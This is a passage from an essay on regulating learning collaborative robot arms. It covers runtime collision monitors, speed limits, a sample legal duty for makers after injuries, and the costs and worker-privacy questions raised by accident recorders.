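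1. It takes the next short piece of the intended movement and adds a braking manoeuvre to the end.
2. It calculates everywhere the arm could be during that time and everywhere the person's body could be, for example by assuming that no body part moves faster than 1.6 metres per second.
3. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm carries out the intended movement.
4. If they do, the monitor works out whether the arm could trap the person or only push them aside. It then checks that the arm's kinetic energy would stay below the injury limit for that body part and kind of contact.
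5. If the energy is too high, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

Every approved movement therefore comes with a safe way to stop. This holds whatever the learned controller does, so nobody has to understand the controller to trust the limit. But the guarantee assumes that the error in measuring the person's position stays within a known bound.

That assumption was false in the accident. Suppose the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time a hand can move 48 centimetres and the arm at most 27, so they can meet only if they start within 75 centimetres of each other. The monitor would approve the movement if it used the detector's figure of two metres, but with the true distance of 40 centimetres it would find a possible contact and check the energy.

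A mathematical proof doesn't remove this dependence. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) proves that its monitor chooses a permitted action for every state it receives, but a state that gives a distance as two metres may be wrong. Some newer monitors also use learned perception. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a vision-language model names the hazard before the monitor starts to avoid it. The warehouse arm's monitor needs a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, and someone has to test that sensor with reflective sleeves too.

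A permanent speed limit works without a person detector, but even a low speed isn't safe for every arm. Thumm and colleagues point out that a heavy robot can exceed the limits on contact force at less than 0.25 metres per second, and that the rule allowing this speed is based on blunt shapes. The speed limit has to suit the arm's weight and whatever the arm is holding.

Monitors can also make robots less useful. Standard distance-based monitors stop robots unnecessarily because they rely on cautious assumptions about how people move, according to *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026). The monitor in *VLPSA* (2026) improved collision avoidance in every case but hindered some tasks. Better designs reduce this problem. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) reports less than half the performance loss of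 the best existing safeguards.

If a robot has a good monitor, lawmakers might drop the duty to explain and make the maker strictly liable instead. An injured worker would then have to prove only that the arm caused the injury, without paying an expert to study a neural network. Strict liability is a strong option for compensation but does less for prevention, because a maker might find it cheaper to pay for an occasional wrist injury than to look for the cause. A maker that did find the cause would also have no duty to tell other warehouses with the same arm.

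### Vecellio Segate and Daly's proposals

Vecellio Segate and Daly want a new EU regulation for collaborative robots that learn. They would have the robots enforce workplace safety rules themselves, subject to several controls.

One proposal would set legal limits on learning, including on the number and complexity of the connections a robot makes between pieces of data. Its proponents admit that this is "easier said than done". Nobody has shown how many connections are dangerous, and a very simple detector could still misjudge a sleeve. The proposal would also pause learning at critical moments. This is easier to check, but a detector can make the same mistake while its learning is paused.

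Inspectors would reassess each robot from scratch at regular intervals. Vecellio Segate and Daly themselves raise the main objection, that a robot's behaviour may change suddenly as it learns, so passing an inspection may mean little a week later. For frozen controllers, it would make more sense to reassess each new version before installation.

A public registry would list these reviews and let anyone submit observations. But Vecellio Segate and Daly expect hundreds of millions of robots, most of them customised, and accept that tracking how each one learns would cost too much. A registry of frozen versions and their known failures would be far smaller. The warehouse could have used it to check whether its detector had trouble with reflective clothing.

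At least one person in the firm should always be able to switch a robot off. That person need not be able to redirect it, because someone untrained might make things worse. A switch would have been too slow to prevent the accident, and switching a robot off can also be dangerous. In the exoskeleton trial's story, the frame stiffened when it lost power, and the paramedic couldn't move the wearer's injured arm. A law should require a safe way to stop a robot, including a way to free anyone it has trapped.

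Their last proposal adds a skill to the six that industry standards already test, such as keeping a safe distance. The robot would monitor the pace and results of its own learning and switch itself off before it caused harm. But a robot can react only to harm it can recognise, and the arm's data indicated that nobody was near. An outside monitor with its own sensor would be a better safeguard.

### A sample duty

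The following text is an illustration and not an existing or proposed law.

1. When a person could be within reach, conventional software must limit the machine's speed and force to levels that are safe on contact. It must not rely on the learned controller or on the sensors and detector that the controller uses.
2. Before sale, the maker must test the machine with the clothing, lighting and loads expected at work, let the assessor add tests, and publish the conditions in which it failed.
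3. The machine must signal any movement above the safe contact speed early enough for a person to move away. The signal must come from the command to the motors.
4. The machine must record what its learned controllers received and produced each time they ran, and which versions were running. The maker must keep a working copy of every version.
5. After an injury, the maker must tell the injured person within 30 days what the machine detected, what it did, and what would have led it to act differently. The injured person may choose which alternative the maker has to address.
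6. An independent expert must be able to check this answer by running the controller again. The maker must also state what it doesn't know.
7. Employers must not use the records to assess or discipline workers.

The duty names the injured person because existing rules often omit them. Hummel and colleagues note that the AI Act mainly regulates the companies that provide and deploy a system and barely addresses its users.

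Before the robot is sold, the regulator would see the results of tests with reflective sleeves, and the maker would have to correct or publish any error they revealed. The regulator could also read the code that limits the arm's speed. If that code kept the arm at 0.25 metres per second near the worker, the arm would have about one-thirteenth of the kinetic energy it had at 0.9 metres per second.

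Several things would have to go wrong for the accident to happen anyway. Suppose this warehouse's jackets have a kind of strip that nobody tested, and someone has knocked the speed limiter's separate scanner out of alignment. A lamp lights up 0.75 seconds before the arm is due to move at 0.9 metres per second, which gives the worker just enough time to pull a hand away. But the worker is looking down at the parcel, misses the lamp and breaks a wrist.

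The court would receive an image showing the worker 40 centimetres away, the detector's figure of two metres, the scanner's readings and the command to move at 0.9 metres per second. An expert could rerun the controller with the correct distance and get 0.3 metres per second. The expert could then test a plain sleeve and the reflective one on a dummy to confirm what had misled the detector. The parties could still argue about who moved the scanner, but the court wouldn't have to guess what the arm had detected.

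No one would still know why the network interprets these strips as a person two metres away, which other garments have the same effect, or how often it happens. No short description of the whole network could reliably fill these gaps, but the sixth clause would require the maker to admit them. The warehouse could then decide whether to keep using the arm.

### Costs, storage and the privacy of workers

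Makers would pay for the recorder and the stored versions, and would pass some of the cost on to warehouses. Makers already have reason to spend part of that money. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists full recordings of sensors and control variables among the things engineers want to help them find out why a robot failed.

An injured worker usually can't afford an independent investigation, so the money has to come from elsewhere. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) wanted investigation teams to include independent experts and one of the maker's engineers, but they found no agency that investigates accidents with robots that work among people. A levy on robots could pay for one. If one robot arm in a thousand injured someone each year and each investigation cost €50,000, the levy would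 be €50 per arm per year.

How long a recorder keeps data depends on what it is for. According to Winfield and colleagues, aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and those in cars as little as 30 seconds. For the arm, recording 30 images a second at 100 kilobytes each would fill about 260 gigabytes a day. The recorder could therefore overwrite the images daily and save only the 180 megabytes from the minute around each contact or sudden stop. The warehouse could keep these excerpts for at least the three years in which an injured person can normally sue, and longer if a case is still open. Workers should also have a button that saves the last minute after a near miss.

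Recording workers all day creates a risk even if the warehouse deletes most of the images. In the exoskeleton trial, the recorder was meant for investigating the robot, but the investigators also used its log to judge whether the wearer had pushed a colleague during an argument. The log showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault had stopped the recorder from storing the muscle signals, so they couldn't be sure.

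Blurring faces helps protect privacy during ordinary viewing, but the detector might respond differently to a blurred image, which would make the rerun unreliable. The recorder could encrypt the original images and release them only to the injured person, an investigator or a court.

Aviation has a stricter rule, under which information from major accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This encourages witnesses to speak openly, but the same rule for robots would deprive the injured worker of the best evidence. A compromise would protect what colleagues tell investigators and let the worker use the arm's record in court.
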